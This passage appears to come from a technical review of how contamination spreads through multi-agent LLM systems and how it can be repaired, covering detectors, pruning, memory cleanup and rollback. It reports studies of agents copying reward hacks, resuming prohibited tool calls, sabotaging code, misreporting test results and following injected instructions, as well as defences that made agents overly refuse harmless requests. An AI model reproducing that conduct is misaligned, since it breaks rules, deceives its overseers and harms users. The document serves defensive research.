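Suppose the rate of spread is 0.6 and the rate of recovery is 0.2. The infected share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.6, or two thirds, even though the repair keeps correcting agents. Doubling the recovery rate to 0.4 still leaves a third of the group infected. The contamination dies out only if the recovery rate is 0.6 or more.

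In this model, the starting number of infected agents doesn't change the final infected share. If a big one-time repair misses a few agents and corrections then return to a rate of 0.2, the infected share climbs back to two thirds. In a small team, chance might end the spread first. Unaided recovery is unlikely to prevent the rebound, since Xie and colleagues measured it at no more than 0.025 per round.

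The rate of spread, β, depends on how many neighbours each agent has. If each link adds 0.1 to β, six links per agent give a β of 0.6. With three links, β is 0.3, and a recovery rate of 0.2 leaves one third of the group infected. With two links, the contamination dies out. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* describes the same relationship for groups whose members have similar numbers of neighbours.

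A small experiment with recent agents is consistent with this. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) describes introducing a false claim through one of six agents running on Grok 4.3. That agent directly infected an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours, 1.33 when it had four and 1.67 when it had five. A third of its neighbours adopted the claim in each case, so the claim reached more agents because the first agent had more links.

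Corrections can also wear off in Niu and colleagues' model. An agent that has rejected a claim becomes susceptible again once it loses access to the evidence against the claim. A repair should therefore change the agent's latest reply and also store the correction where the agent will keep reading it, such as in its long-term memory.

Corrections can spread between agents too. *Cowpox* (2025) describes a defence for groups of agents that store and retrieve images, where one malicious image can infect the group. A few agents under the defender's control look for suspicious outputs and create a harmless "cure" sample. Other agents then retrieve the cure instead of the malicious image.

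However, according to *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), the cure must convert infected agents more readily than the infection converts clean ones or returns to cured ones. Cured agents also keep retrieving the cure, so they lose some of the variety of healthy agents. The paper instead proposes diagnosing infected agents and cleaning each one locally.

### Whether agents recover or resist unaided

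Repair would be much easier if agents usually rejected bad work. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this at Tencent with 20 simulated administrative and technical tasks. Each task offered a safe action and a prohibited one, and a protected log recorded which one the agent carried out.

The agents faced each task under three conditions. They received a legitimate request, a direct malicious request, or a history in which an earlier agent had already begun the malicious task. A modified Qwen model had written these histories, which ended with a harmful tool call waiting to run. The new agent's only instruction was to continue. The table shows how often each model carried out the prohibited action:

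| Model | Normal task (%) | Direct malicious request (%) | Resumed unsafe work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

Agents that almost never caused harm on normal tasks often caused harm when they took over another agent's unsafe work. Most were also more likely to finish this harmful work than to agree to the same goal when asked directly. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, each run once, but the gap between normal and resumed work is large for every model.

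The agents that caused no harm had not necessarily recovered. Wu and colleagues also truncated the unsafe histories to about a quarter, a half or three quarters of their length. DeepSeek then carried out no prohibited actions in 60 runs, but it never completed the task safely. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

The shortened histories also suggest that a correction should remove pending tool calls first. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 runs whose history still included a complete tool call at the cut, and in none of the 38 whose history stopped partway through text. The pending call may matter more than the reasoning that led to it, so an editor who cleans an agent's explanation but leaves a bad pending call could miss the most dangerous part.

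The study used synthetic histories and tested one handover at a time. It did not observe contamination spreading through a group. A much larger set of experiments followed bad behaviour from agent to agent.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Agents working alone cheated this way 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. After seeing a cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated.

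Rejecting the cheat had only a modest effect. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated. Reversing an earlier acceptance also helped modestly, with copying falling from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had overturned the decision and penalised the cheater.

The rejected code could still help an agent trying to cheat, because it showed how to pass the faulty test. Vaid did not test whether removing the code from the record would stop the copying. The experiment therefore shows the weakness of labelling bad content but leaving it visible, a milder intervention than rewriting it.

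Warnings worked better when they came early. When the cheat had no label, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted one. If the group has already approved a false claim, a repair may therefore need to withdraw the approval as well as correct the claim.

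The contamination also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, even though the record for the new problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated on 39% of problems if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. So giving a contaminated agent a new context and a short set of notes may work better than correcting its last reply, provided the notes are clean.

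In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Corrected agents in such a network would return to the neighbours most likely to infect them again.

Most of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the accepted cheat. A team of equally resistant agents might need little repair for this kind of contamination, though that resistance wouldn't help it notice a plausible but wrong price.

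### Correction at the end of a chain

A final correction stage has given much better results. In *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers*, McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues (2026) built a chain of agents that plan and write short programs, and told the engineer agent to insert subtle bugs with misleading comments. In one version, a reviewer agent could report problems, but no agent could act on them. In the other, an agent called the Fixer received the report and rewrote the code.

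With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, the honest chain solved 97.6% of 164 problems. Sabotage reduced this to 43.9% without the Fixer and 97.0% with it. Every agent ran on the same model, so the Fixer was no more capable than the saboteur. Larger models were better at both hiding and repairing bugs.

The reviewer and Fixer had two advantages over the agents in Vaid's experiments. Both had the original problem, which the saboteur had not changed, so they could check the code against it. The Fixer also replaced the bad code at the end of the chain, where no other agent could copy it or pass it back.

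Even with the correction stage, the sabotaged chain failed 19 problems that the honest chain solved, across the four models with at least 9 billion parameters. The reviewer approved the bad code in seven of them. In one of those seven cases, it claimed that the code had passed a test it would have failed, because the reviewer reasoned about the code without running it.

In another 11 cases, the reviewer reported a problem but the Fixer's code still failed. One Fixer received an accurate description of a bug and added an unrelated optimisation instead of fixing it. The last failure was a software mistake. The reviewer found the bug, but its report included the phrase that meant "no issues", so the program skipped the Fixer. Running the tests after the repair would be a simple way to catch many of these failures.

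McAllister and colleagues compromised only the engineer, and the agents before it were honest. A false claim from the first agent in the chain could mislead the Fixer too. In the laptop team, for example, every agent after S works from the same wrong price, so a Fixer placed after W would need to look the price up again. Even if the Fixer corrected the report, S's notes and A's spreadsheet would still contain the error when the next task began.

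## Cutting agents off and the cost to useful collaboration

Cutting off a suspect agent is fast and needs no new text from a language model, because it doesn't try to restore the right content as replay and individual correction do. However, the team loses whatever useful work the agent was doing.

### Blocking or removing a suspect

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, block a suspect's outgoing messages. After each round, a graph neural network reads what the agents have written and who received it, then gives each agent a probability of being compromised. G-Safeguard removes some links from the next round:

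E(t+1) ← E(t+1) \ {(i, j) : the detector flagged agent i after round t}

E(t+1) is the set of open links, and (i, j) is the link from agent i to agent j. A flagged agent still receives messages from the others, so they could in principle correct it, but they no longer receive its messages.

Blocking is good at stopping spread. In a random graph of DeepSeek-V3 agents under prompt attack, 23.8% of agents gave bad answers to commonsense questions before exchanging any messages. After three rounds, the attack success rate was 76.3% without a defence and 32.2% with G-Safeguard. *BlindGuard* (2025), which presents a rival detector, reports a separate test under memory attack, in which G-Safeguard reduced the rate from 48.0% to 13.0%.

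When the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes. In the random graph, the success rate was 24.2% with G-Safeguard and 17.5% without it. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard's detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, so it may have silenced some Claude agents that were resisting the attack.

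*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) removes suspect agents altogether. Its detector, which needs no labelled attacks, learns to reconstruct the agents' responses and links from a compressed summary. GUARDIAN treats badly reconstructed agents as anomalous and drops the one with the highest anomaly score from later rounds. In one example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed an attacker after the first round and a hallucinating agent after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

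GUARDIAN may also remove an agent even when none is faulty. When four agents wrote biographies, GUARDIAN averaged 9.00 model calls per task in every test, including those without an attacker. Always dropping one agent after each of the first two rounds would produce this average, since 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. In the biography tests without an attacker, its detection score was 67%. The score gives extra weight to early rounds, but it suggests that about a third of the removals were of sound agents.

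*Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentXposed, a system for finding attackers that hide their intentions. It scores each agent on six personality traits, watches for changes and questions suspects using a method adapted from police interrogation. It can then respond in two ways. Guide reminds the agent of its role and task to try to bring it back to useful work. Kick removes the agent, which the researchers suggest for high-risk situations where guidance may not be enough. In one set of tests, 16% of the agents that AgentXposed flagged were innocent, and it missed more than a fifth of the attackers.

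### What W lacks without A

Suppose the system removes A because its total of $36,000 is wrong. W still receives the $40,000 budget from B but has no total to compare it with, and C has nothing to check. W can't calculate the total itself because S sends the unit price only to A. W can therefore report the budget, but not whether it covers the laptops.

Removing A also discards its correct note that the laptop can run the company's software. And if someone later corrects the price in S's notes, the correction can't reach W. The contamination may remain too, because S still has the wrong price, and if the system blocks only A's future messages, W may still have the $36,000 in its context.

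Cutting agents off also leaves a group that votes with fewer independent opinions. If five agents each have an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. With three agents, the majority is right 90% of the time. The loss is probably smaller when the agents run on the same model, because they are likely to share some mistakes.

Removing honest agents by mistake can even let the attackers win the vote. Five honest agents outvote three attackers, but the vote is tied if the detector removes two of the honest agents, and the attackers win if it removes three. This may help explain a poor result for Kick in Zhou and colleagues' work on INFA-Guard. On mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate after three rounds was 35.7% with Kick, compared with 18.0% without any defence.

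Removing agents does less harm when they are interchangeable. GUARDIAN's agents had no separate roles, and removing some of them improved accuracy even without an attacker. With GPT-4o, an ordinary debate solved 52.3% of a set of mathematics problems and GUARDIAN solved 78.5%, but DyLAN, which selects agents during a task to improve performance, solved 76.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from organising the debate better rather than from finding contaminated agents.

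### Swapping repair for pruning

Yan and colleagues compared pruning with source repair inside the same system. They kept PropGuard's search and diagnosis, but replaced the cleaning and replay with direct pruning of what the diagnosis had found. These are the results on the random graph, in percent:

| Attack | ASR, no defence | ASR, pruning | ASR, repair | MDSR, no defence | MDSR, pruning | MDSR, repair |
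|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (commonsense questions) | 45.3 | 22.7 | 18.3 | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Tool | 48.3 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Memory | 45.7 | 11.3 | 7.7 | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |

Pruning was much better than doing nothing. It achieved 84% to 93% of repair's reduction in ASR, but only 77% to 79% of its gain in MDSR. So pruning was better at reducing bad behaviour than at helping the group succeed, which fits Yan and colleagues' explanation that it also blocks useful information. Under tool attack, 13.3% of tasks failed with pruning, compared with 3.3% with repair.

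The percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per attack, which would make the differences in MDSR only four, six and five tasks. All three differences favour repair, but their exact sizes are uncertain.

Zhou and colleagues made a similar change to INFA-Guard, using pruning instead of replacing attackers and rewriting infected agents' replies. ASR rose to 12.9% and MDSR fell to 86.5%, the largest loss from removing any part of the system. Because they removed replacement and rewriting together, the result can't show which mattered more.

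The agents in these tests all worked on the same question. Pruning would probably do more damage in a team like the laptop one, where no other agent does A's job.

### Why scores under attack miss the cost

Because MDSR covers only contaminated runs, a defence could remove an honest agent from every clean run and still have a perfect score. If c is the share of runs that are contaminated, the overall success rate is

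c × MDSR + (1 − c) × K

where K is the success rate on clean runs with the defence switched on. If 1% of runs are contaminated, K has 99 times as much weight as MDSR.

Researchers seldom report the data needed to estimate how much useful collaboration is lost when agents are cut off. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most published evaluations leave out the false positive rate, which is how often a defence flags legitimate behaviour. The survey calls a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

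Much lower rates can still cause trouble when contamination is rare. Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times, 1% of the runs are contaminated, and the detector catches all of the contamination but also flags 5% of clean runs:

- 100 runs are contaminated, and the detector flags all 100.
- 9,900 runs are clean, and the detector flags 495.
- Of the 595 alarms, 495 are false, or about five in six.

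Suppose the system prunes an agent after every alarm, with the same benefit as in Yan and colleagues' prompt-attack test. The success rate on contaminated runs rises from 55.0% to 76.7%, so about 22 more of them succeed. But false alarms also remove an agent from 495 clean runs. If more than about 4% of those runs fail as a result, pruning causes more failures than it prevents. If 10% of all runs were contaminated, pruning could make almost half of the wrongly flagged runs fail before it caused more failures than it prevented.

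Counting failures treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. A company might accept 30 spoiled reports to prevent one fraudulent payment. But it can't make that choice sensibly without knowing how many reports the defence spoils.

A detector's false alarm rate can also look better than it is. Many detectors check every agent after every round, so a run with eight agents and three rounds involves 24 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, 21% of clean runs will have at least one. A method that must cut off a fixed number of agents will have false alarms in every clean run, whereas one that uses a threshold can cut off none.

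### Measuring the cost to cooperation

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both safety and cooperation. The study tested warnings and planted memories instead of cutting agents off, but its results show how much an evaluation can miss about cooperation if it measures only attacks.

The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager, a literature reviewer and a robot technician. The manager received an ordinary research task and began assigning work. After the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent one agent a malicious instruction meant to make the team cause an explosion. They never sent it to the manager, which had authority over the others, or to the technician, which would probably have carried it out directly. The instruction therefore had to spread to other agents to do any damage.

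They compared four defences, each given to every agent:

- A passive warning told agents to watch for suspicious messages.
- An active warning also told them to alert the others.
- A passive "vaccine" was a false memory of receiving a malicious request and refusing it.
- An active vaccine was a false memory of refusing such a request and warning colleagues.

None of the defences mentioned explosions. For each combination of defence and model, the researchers ran 36 simulations, using 12 malicious instructions three times each. They tested five OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier.

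A separate experiment measured cooperation. The researchers took 30 agents from earlier, unattacked simulations, each with a history of seven messages, and gave them six requests that were unusual but harmless. GPT-4o judged whether the agents complied. The table shows the averages across the five models:

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion (%) | Harmless requests accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
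| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive warning | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active warning | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

Both kinds of defence reduced the number of messages from compromised agents. The largest reduction was 2.8 messages, for GPT-4 Turbo with a passive warning. In one simulation with active vaccines, the first agent fell for the malicious instruction, but its message made the others suspicious. They contacted one another and contained the spread.

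The warnings made agents much less cooperative, while the vaccines had almost no effect on cooperation. The drop was most extreme for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Explosions occurred in about a fifth of its undefended simulations and in none with either warning, but the share of harmless requests it accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive warning and to 16.7% with the active one.

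So the "tax" in the paper's title isn't inevitable. On average, the active vaccine was the safest option and didn't measurably reduce useful collaboration. But results varied by model, and both warnings made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe. A vaccine is also a slightly awkward defence against contamination, because it puts a false record in the agent's memory. Anyone who later searches that memory for contamination would need to know the record is deliberate.

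Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting strange requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. They didn't measure whether the warned agents finished their research, and some hesitation about an odd request may be healthy. The study also covered only one laboratory and one kind of harm. Current models may be better at telling unusual requests from malicious ones, so the sizes of these effects may differ for them.

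### What each response does to sound work

A false alarm does the most harm when the response is hard to undo. In the debate about light fixtures, cutting off the three honest agents that PropGuard's risk scorer rated most suspicious would have left one right answer against four wrong ones. With source repair, the false alarm caused only one unnecessary regeneration.

Rewriting keeps the agent in the team but may remove a valid objection. INFA-Guard's editor receives the other agents' messages along with instructions to give the correct answer, so it may treat disagreement as a mistake. Suppose C wrote, "I can't approve this until someone confirms the price." If no other agent has questioned the $900, the editor might change C's reply to an approval, and the company would lose its only warning.

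Useful objections can also look like an attack. In one attack that Xie and colleagues tested in their work on AgentXposed, an agent pretends to be careful and slows the team down by raising needless concerns. When the agents worked as equals, this attack only lowered their accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 85% to 83%, but it raised token use by about two thirds. A checker that asks for a second source would also slow the team down, so a detector that is good at catching time-wasters might remove the agent most likely to notice the wrong price.

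Replay keeps every contributor and lets them disagree again, but everyone has to wait, and a correct answer may change. The reruns in *Repair or Resample?* showed this risk on hard tasks. A system can reduce the risk by keeping the original work until the replay is complete. If the cleaned source reaches the same conclusion, the alarm was probably false and the system can restore the original.

### When cutting off is still right

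Cutting agents off makes most sense when contamination is spreading faster than anyone can trace it. When Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on a group of 65 agents, the attack success rate rose from 9.6% to 50.8% over three rounds without a defence, but only from 6.9% to 11.5% with blocking. A group that size can also spare a few agents if all its members do the same job.

Acting quickly matters more when agents have many links. Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, found that contamination spreads faster in denser networks. As more agents repeat the bad content, a detector also becomes less able to tell attackers from honest agents, so waiting for more evidence can make the diagnosis less accurate.

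Cutting an agent off is also reasonable when there is no safe way to replay. The record may be too incomplete to show what depended on the source, or the source may belong to another company that won't clean it. Replay is also unsafe if S can find the price only on a page that still lists $900, so it is better to stop S's messages and have W report that the price is unconfirmed.

Cutting an agent off doesn't have to be permanent. A system can hold a suspect agent's messages without deleting its state, then trace the contamination, repair the agent and reconnect it. The other agents need checking too, because some may already be compromised by the time the detector finds an attacker, as G-Safeguard acknowledges. In the laptop team, this would mean pausing S and holding W's report while someone confirms the price, then re-running A, C and W. If S can't safely return, another agent needs to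 take over looking up prices.

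## What replay cannot undo in memory and in the outside world

Suppose the company has corrected S's price and re-run A, C and W, so the report now lists the laptops as over budget. But before anyone noticed the error, W had saved a note in the team's shared memory that this laptop is affordable and had ordered forty from a supplier. If the dependency graph has no path from the price to the note, the replay leaves the note in place. Replay cannot cancel the order, whatever the graph contains, because exact replay assumes that the agents have made no lasting changes to the outside world.

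### How summaries hide contamination

A summary can keep the influence of bad content while losing the words that would identify it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, call this memory laundering. They simulated pairs of online discussions that differed in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents had the same neutral instructions in both versions, and each read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was replying to. A classifier scored the toxicity of every text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling it toxic.

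In 200 pairs run on GPT-4o-mini, every stored summary scored below the threshold. But the messages agents wrote after reading these summaries averaged 0.141 in the hostile versions and 0.001 in the constructive ones. A laundered summary might report that the discussion has become heated and participants strongly disagree. It contains no insults but may still make the next reply more hostile.

Some of this gap came from the message being answered, which the agent read in full. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was still 0.097, although average toxicity across all later messages rose by just 0.012. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was only 0.015 even when agents read both the summary and the message. So summaries can carry hidden influence, but its size depends heavily on the model and on what else the agent reads.

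Cleaning the finished summaries reduced the GPT-4o-mini gap from 0.140 to 0.086, while cleaning each message before the system stored and summarised it reduced the gap to less than 0.001. The comparison is somewhat biased towards early cleaning, because early cleaning also cleaned the message that the next agent read in full. Even so, if the original messages still exist, cleaning them and writing a new summary is probably better than editing the old one.

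### When a memory store returns withdrawn facts

Many memory systems mark an outdated fact as revoked instead of deleting it, so that people can still check the history. This is safe only if agents stop receiving the fact as though it were current. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five such systems with pairs of contradictory policies. For example, an old policy might let a single reviewer approve a software release, while its replacement forbids this. An agent asked the memory system an ordinary question, then chose between a safe action and the one the old policy allowed.

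None of the five handled revocation reliably, but they failed in different ways:

- Cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded the revocation when they had to infer it from ordinary text, and they stored both policies.
- Zep recorded it in six of nine scenarios but left the mark out of its replies, so an application could not filter out the revoked policy.
- Graphiti included the mark in its replies but returned the revoked policy anyway. Mem0 did the same when the researchers entered the revocation explicitly and turned off its default filter.

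When the revocation was entered explicitly, Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 still returned the old policy every time and ranked it above its replacement. Agents then took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, with rates from 15% to 60% across nine models. Filtering out revoked facts before the agent read anything reduced the unsafe rate to zero. Instructing agents to ignore outdated facts reduced it only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed them which policy was outdated.

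The filter works less well once an agent has acted on the old policy and stored its decision. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by adding such decisions to the store as new records. With the filter on, agents later given related tasks still took the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs. The filter did not remove the decisions because they were current records that nobody had revoked. When Graphiti's own software processed the decisions instead, it stored only 12% of them, and agents took the unsafe action in 8% to 13% of runs.

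A shared store also makes review less useful. In another test, a reviewer agent queried the store itself without seeing the first agent's proposal. It still chose the unsafe action in 96% of the runs where the first agent had done so. The figure was 82% when the first agent did not store its decision. When the filter covered every agent's reads from the start, no agent took the unsafe action. A repair therefore has to cover every agent that reads the store and the conclusions those agents have already written to it.

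### Withdrawing derived memories before rebuilding them

While a repair is under way, other agents may go on reading the contaminated memories. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, prevent this by taking everything derived from the source out of use before rebuilding any of it. Their method, MemoRepair, has four steps:

1. It finds the downstream closure of the source in a record of what produced what, and withdraws the source and everything in the closure.
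2. It works out which of the derived items it could rebuild from clean material. It might recalculate a stored result, for instance, or have a model write a new summary.
3. It chooses which of these are worth the cost.
4. It rebuilds them in order of dependence, and returns an item to use only if the item passes its checks and everything it needs has been repaired too.

For the third step, MemoRepair maximises

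Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j

where xᵢ is 1 if it rebuilds item i and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢ is the item's value, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.3, and a summary worth 5 needs a table worth 2, with each costing 10 to rebuild. The table alone scores 2 − 3 = −1, so it isn't worth rebuilding for its own sake. The summary scores 5 − 3 = 2, which makes the total for both +1, so MemoRepair rebuilds both.

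After a source changed, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to agents. MemoRepair left none. Withdrawing everything would do the same, but MemoRepair also restored 5% to 45% of the items it had considered repairable. Trying to rebuild all of them restored slightly more, 5.5% to 49%, but MemoRepair cost 24% to 43% less. Recovery was lowest when the source had been deleted from long-running conversation memories, since many derived items couldn't be rebuilt without it.

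The complete withdrawal also depends on a complete record. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, and with 5% of links missing the figure was 61.8%. These results are close to what one would expect if a typical item sat at the end of a chain of 20 links, because a single gap hides everything after it:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

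### Skills that outlast their source

Some agents also store skills, which *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) defines as saved procedures, usually text files, that an agent can reuse on later tasks. Resetting the conversation does not clear the skill library, so a bad procedure can affect tasks unrelated to the one that produced it.

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, followed an agent that wrote new skills after each of five rounds of work in a computer terminal. It kept every skill and read the whole library while it worked and while it wrote new ones. Its success rate on 50 tasks rose from 48% in the first round to 62.3% in the third, then fell to 50.0% in the fifth. The researchers then tried removing harmful skills from the final library:

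| Skill library | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| After round 3, the peak (105 skills) | 62.3 |
| After round 5 (179 skills) | 50.0 |
| After round 5, without 8 harmful source skills | 51.7 |
| After round 5, without those skills or any derived from them | 56.7 |

Removing the eight sources recovered only 1.7 of the 12.3 lost points. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had influenced two later skills, on merging and rebasing. After the first was deleted, the agent still had the other two and kept failing four of seven related tasks. Removing the eight sources and all the skills derived from them recovered 6.7 points, but this required a record of which skills the agent was reading when it wrote each new one. Existing skill libraries don't keep such a record.

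These differences are small, since with three attempts at each task, 1.7 points is two or three attempts out of 150. Shang and colleagues also overreach when they conclude that no later repair could restore the earlier performance. They tested deletion, which leaves gaps where good skills might have been, and did not re-run rounds 4 and 5 from a clean library. Restoring a saved copy of the round 3 library would presumably bring back most of the lost performance, but the agent would lose 74 newer skills. Their solution is to test each skill before the agent can use it, and the agent then reached 72% with 37 skills.

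An agent can also learn through changes to its model's weights, and cleaning a memory store does not reverse those changes. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, a model scored 12.5% on a measure of how well it had dropped withdrawn material when only the store was repaired. Repairing only the weights gave a score of 85.7%, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information because the derived files were still available. Repairing both gave a score of 86.4%, and no later actions used outdated information.

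### Why restoring an agent can make things worse

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would remove its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep its new name and the message would still be in the wrong person's inbox.

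The paper also examines 95 failed runs of other multi-agent systems. A language model judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would probably have failed again. Almost none of these runs changed a shared system, so restoring state may well fix a smaller share of failures among agents that send messages and spend money.

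A restored agent may also repeat actions it has already taken. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent sends $500 to Bob. Bob runs the service that confirms receipts, and it returns a faulty response that crashes the agent. The system restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored state has no record of the payment, so the agent sends another $500. The bank still has a record of the first transfer, but the second has a new reference number and looks like a separate payment.

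This happened in all 10 simulated-bank trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. The paper also surveys 12 agent frameworks and finds none that guarantees an action will happen exactly once. Users had reported repeated emails and charges.

Restoring an agent can also revive permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent carries it out. If someone then restores the agent to a point between the approval and the deletion, it has the approval again and no memory of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, both attempts to use such an approval for a second customer succeeded when the service checked only that the approval was genuine. The attempts failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

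### Preventing a second payment

A call is idempotent if making it twice has the same effect as making it once. Payment services often achieve this with a reference number. If a second request arrives with the same number, the service returns the earlier result and moves no more money. This protection failed in the example because the language model generated a new number after the restore. It would be safer for the program that runs the agent to create the number and store it where a restore does not affect it. That still won't help with services that don't check for duplicates.

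Another remedy is to log every action that leaves the system and its response. The log must also survive the restore. When the restored agent repeats a call, the system can then return the recorded response without contacting the outside service. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a recovery system, Crab, that supplies saved responses in this way.

ACRFence would combine such a log with a check for calls that mean the same thing but are worded differently. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the logged ones. It ignores details that change from run to run, such as times and reference numbers, and compares those that show intent, such as the recipient and amount. If the new call matches an old one, ACRFence returns the recorded response. If it differs, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. ACRFence also warns an agent that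 is about to reuse an old approval.

Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but have not built ACRFence, so nobody knows how often its comparison would be wrong. Two genuine payments of $500 to Bob could be mistaken for one payment and a repeat, and an attacker might disguise a repeat as a new payment.

These remedies are designed for an agent that should repeat its earlier actions, which is often not the case after a repair. Once W has the right price, it has no reason to order forty laptops. If it orders none, there is no new call to compare with the log, and the original order stands. If it decides to order the 33 laptops that the budget allows, it needs to change the first order, because returning the recorded response for forty would be wrong, and so would placing a second order for 33.

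Shadow execution can reveal these differences by replaying the agents with their outgoing tools disconnected and recording the payments, orders and emails they try to send. Someone then compares this list with the log of what the agents sent originally. Actions in both can stay, those only in the log may need reversing, and those only in the new list still have to be carried out.

*ElephantAgent* includes a related preview, which works out how a request will change the agent's stored state without causing side effects. The system records the change before carrying it out. The preview is meant to protect the agent's own state, so it does not test shadow execution as a repair. Missing replies also limit shadow execution. If W's next step depends on whether the supplier has 33 laptops in stock, the replay has to stop there or continue with a guessed answer.

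### Compensating for actions that stand

An action that should not have happened needs a compensating action, a new one that counteracts it, such as a refund, a cancellation or a correction. *MemTX* (2026) links compensation to memory repair. When someone withdraws a stored belief, the system traces the belief's recorded consequences. It quarantines summaries based on the belief, calls for compensation where an action can be reversed, and lists the remaining actions as irreversible effects that have reached the outside world. If a false belief about refunds led an agent to pay one, the payment appears on that list.

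MemTX labels each tool as reversible or irreversible in advance, but whether an action can be reversed can change over time. The supplier may cancel the laptop order without charge today, charge a fee tomorrow and refuse once the laptops have shipped. Cancelling quickly may therefore matter more than completing the diagnosis. Compensation is itself a side effect, so it needs a reference number and a log entry. Without them, a crash halfway through the repair could produce two refunds.

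Few agent systems support any of this. *Always-On Agents* found rollback in 27 of 435 works, but that count combines three different abilities: restoring an agent's internal state, compensating for a partly finished job, and reversing effects on the outside world. According to the survey, 27 is almost certainly an overcount for the last of these.

### Keeping recovery copies out of the agent's reach

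Restoring an earlier state requires a clean copy of it. An agent that runs on a user's own computer can usually change its own memory, instructions and settings. An attacker who controls the agent can change them too, and can also destroy any backups stored in a folder the agent can write to.

In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) kept backups under a separate system account that the agent could not write to. The backups survived attempts to destroy them with the agent's own permissions, and they restored every corrupted state in the tests. But somebody still had to choose a backup made before the corruption, which is hard because the operating system may be unable to distinguish malicious changes from normal ones. Restoring a backup can also discard legitimate changes made since, and the potential loss varied with the kind of work the agent did.

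Suppose the laptop team makes a backup every night. S reads the wrong price on Monday morning, and the company notices on Thursday afternoon. The last clean copy is from Sunday night, so restoring the whole team would discard nearly four days of B's correct work. Separate backups for each agent would let the company restore S and keep B as it is. A and W could return to their Sunday copies and replay their later work with the right price.

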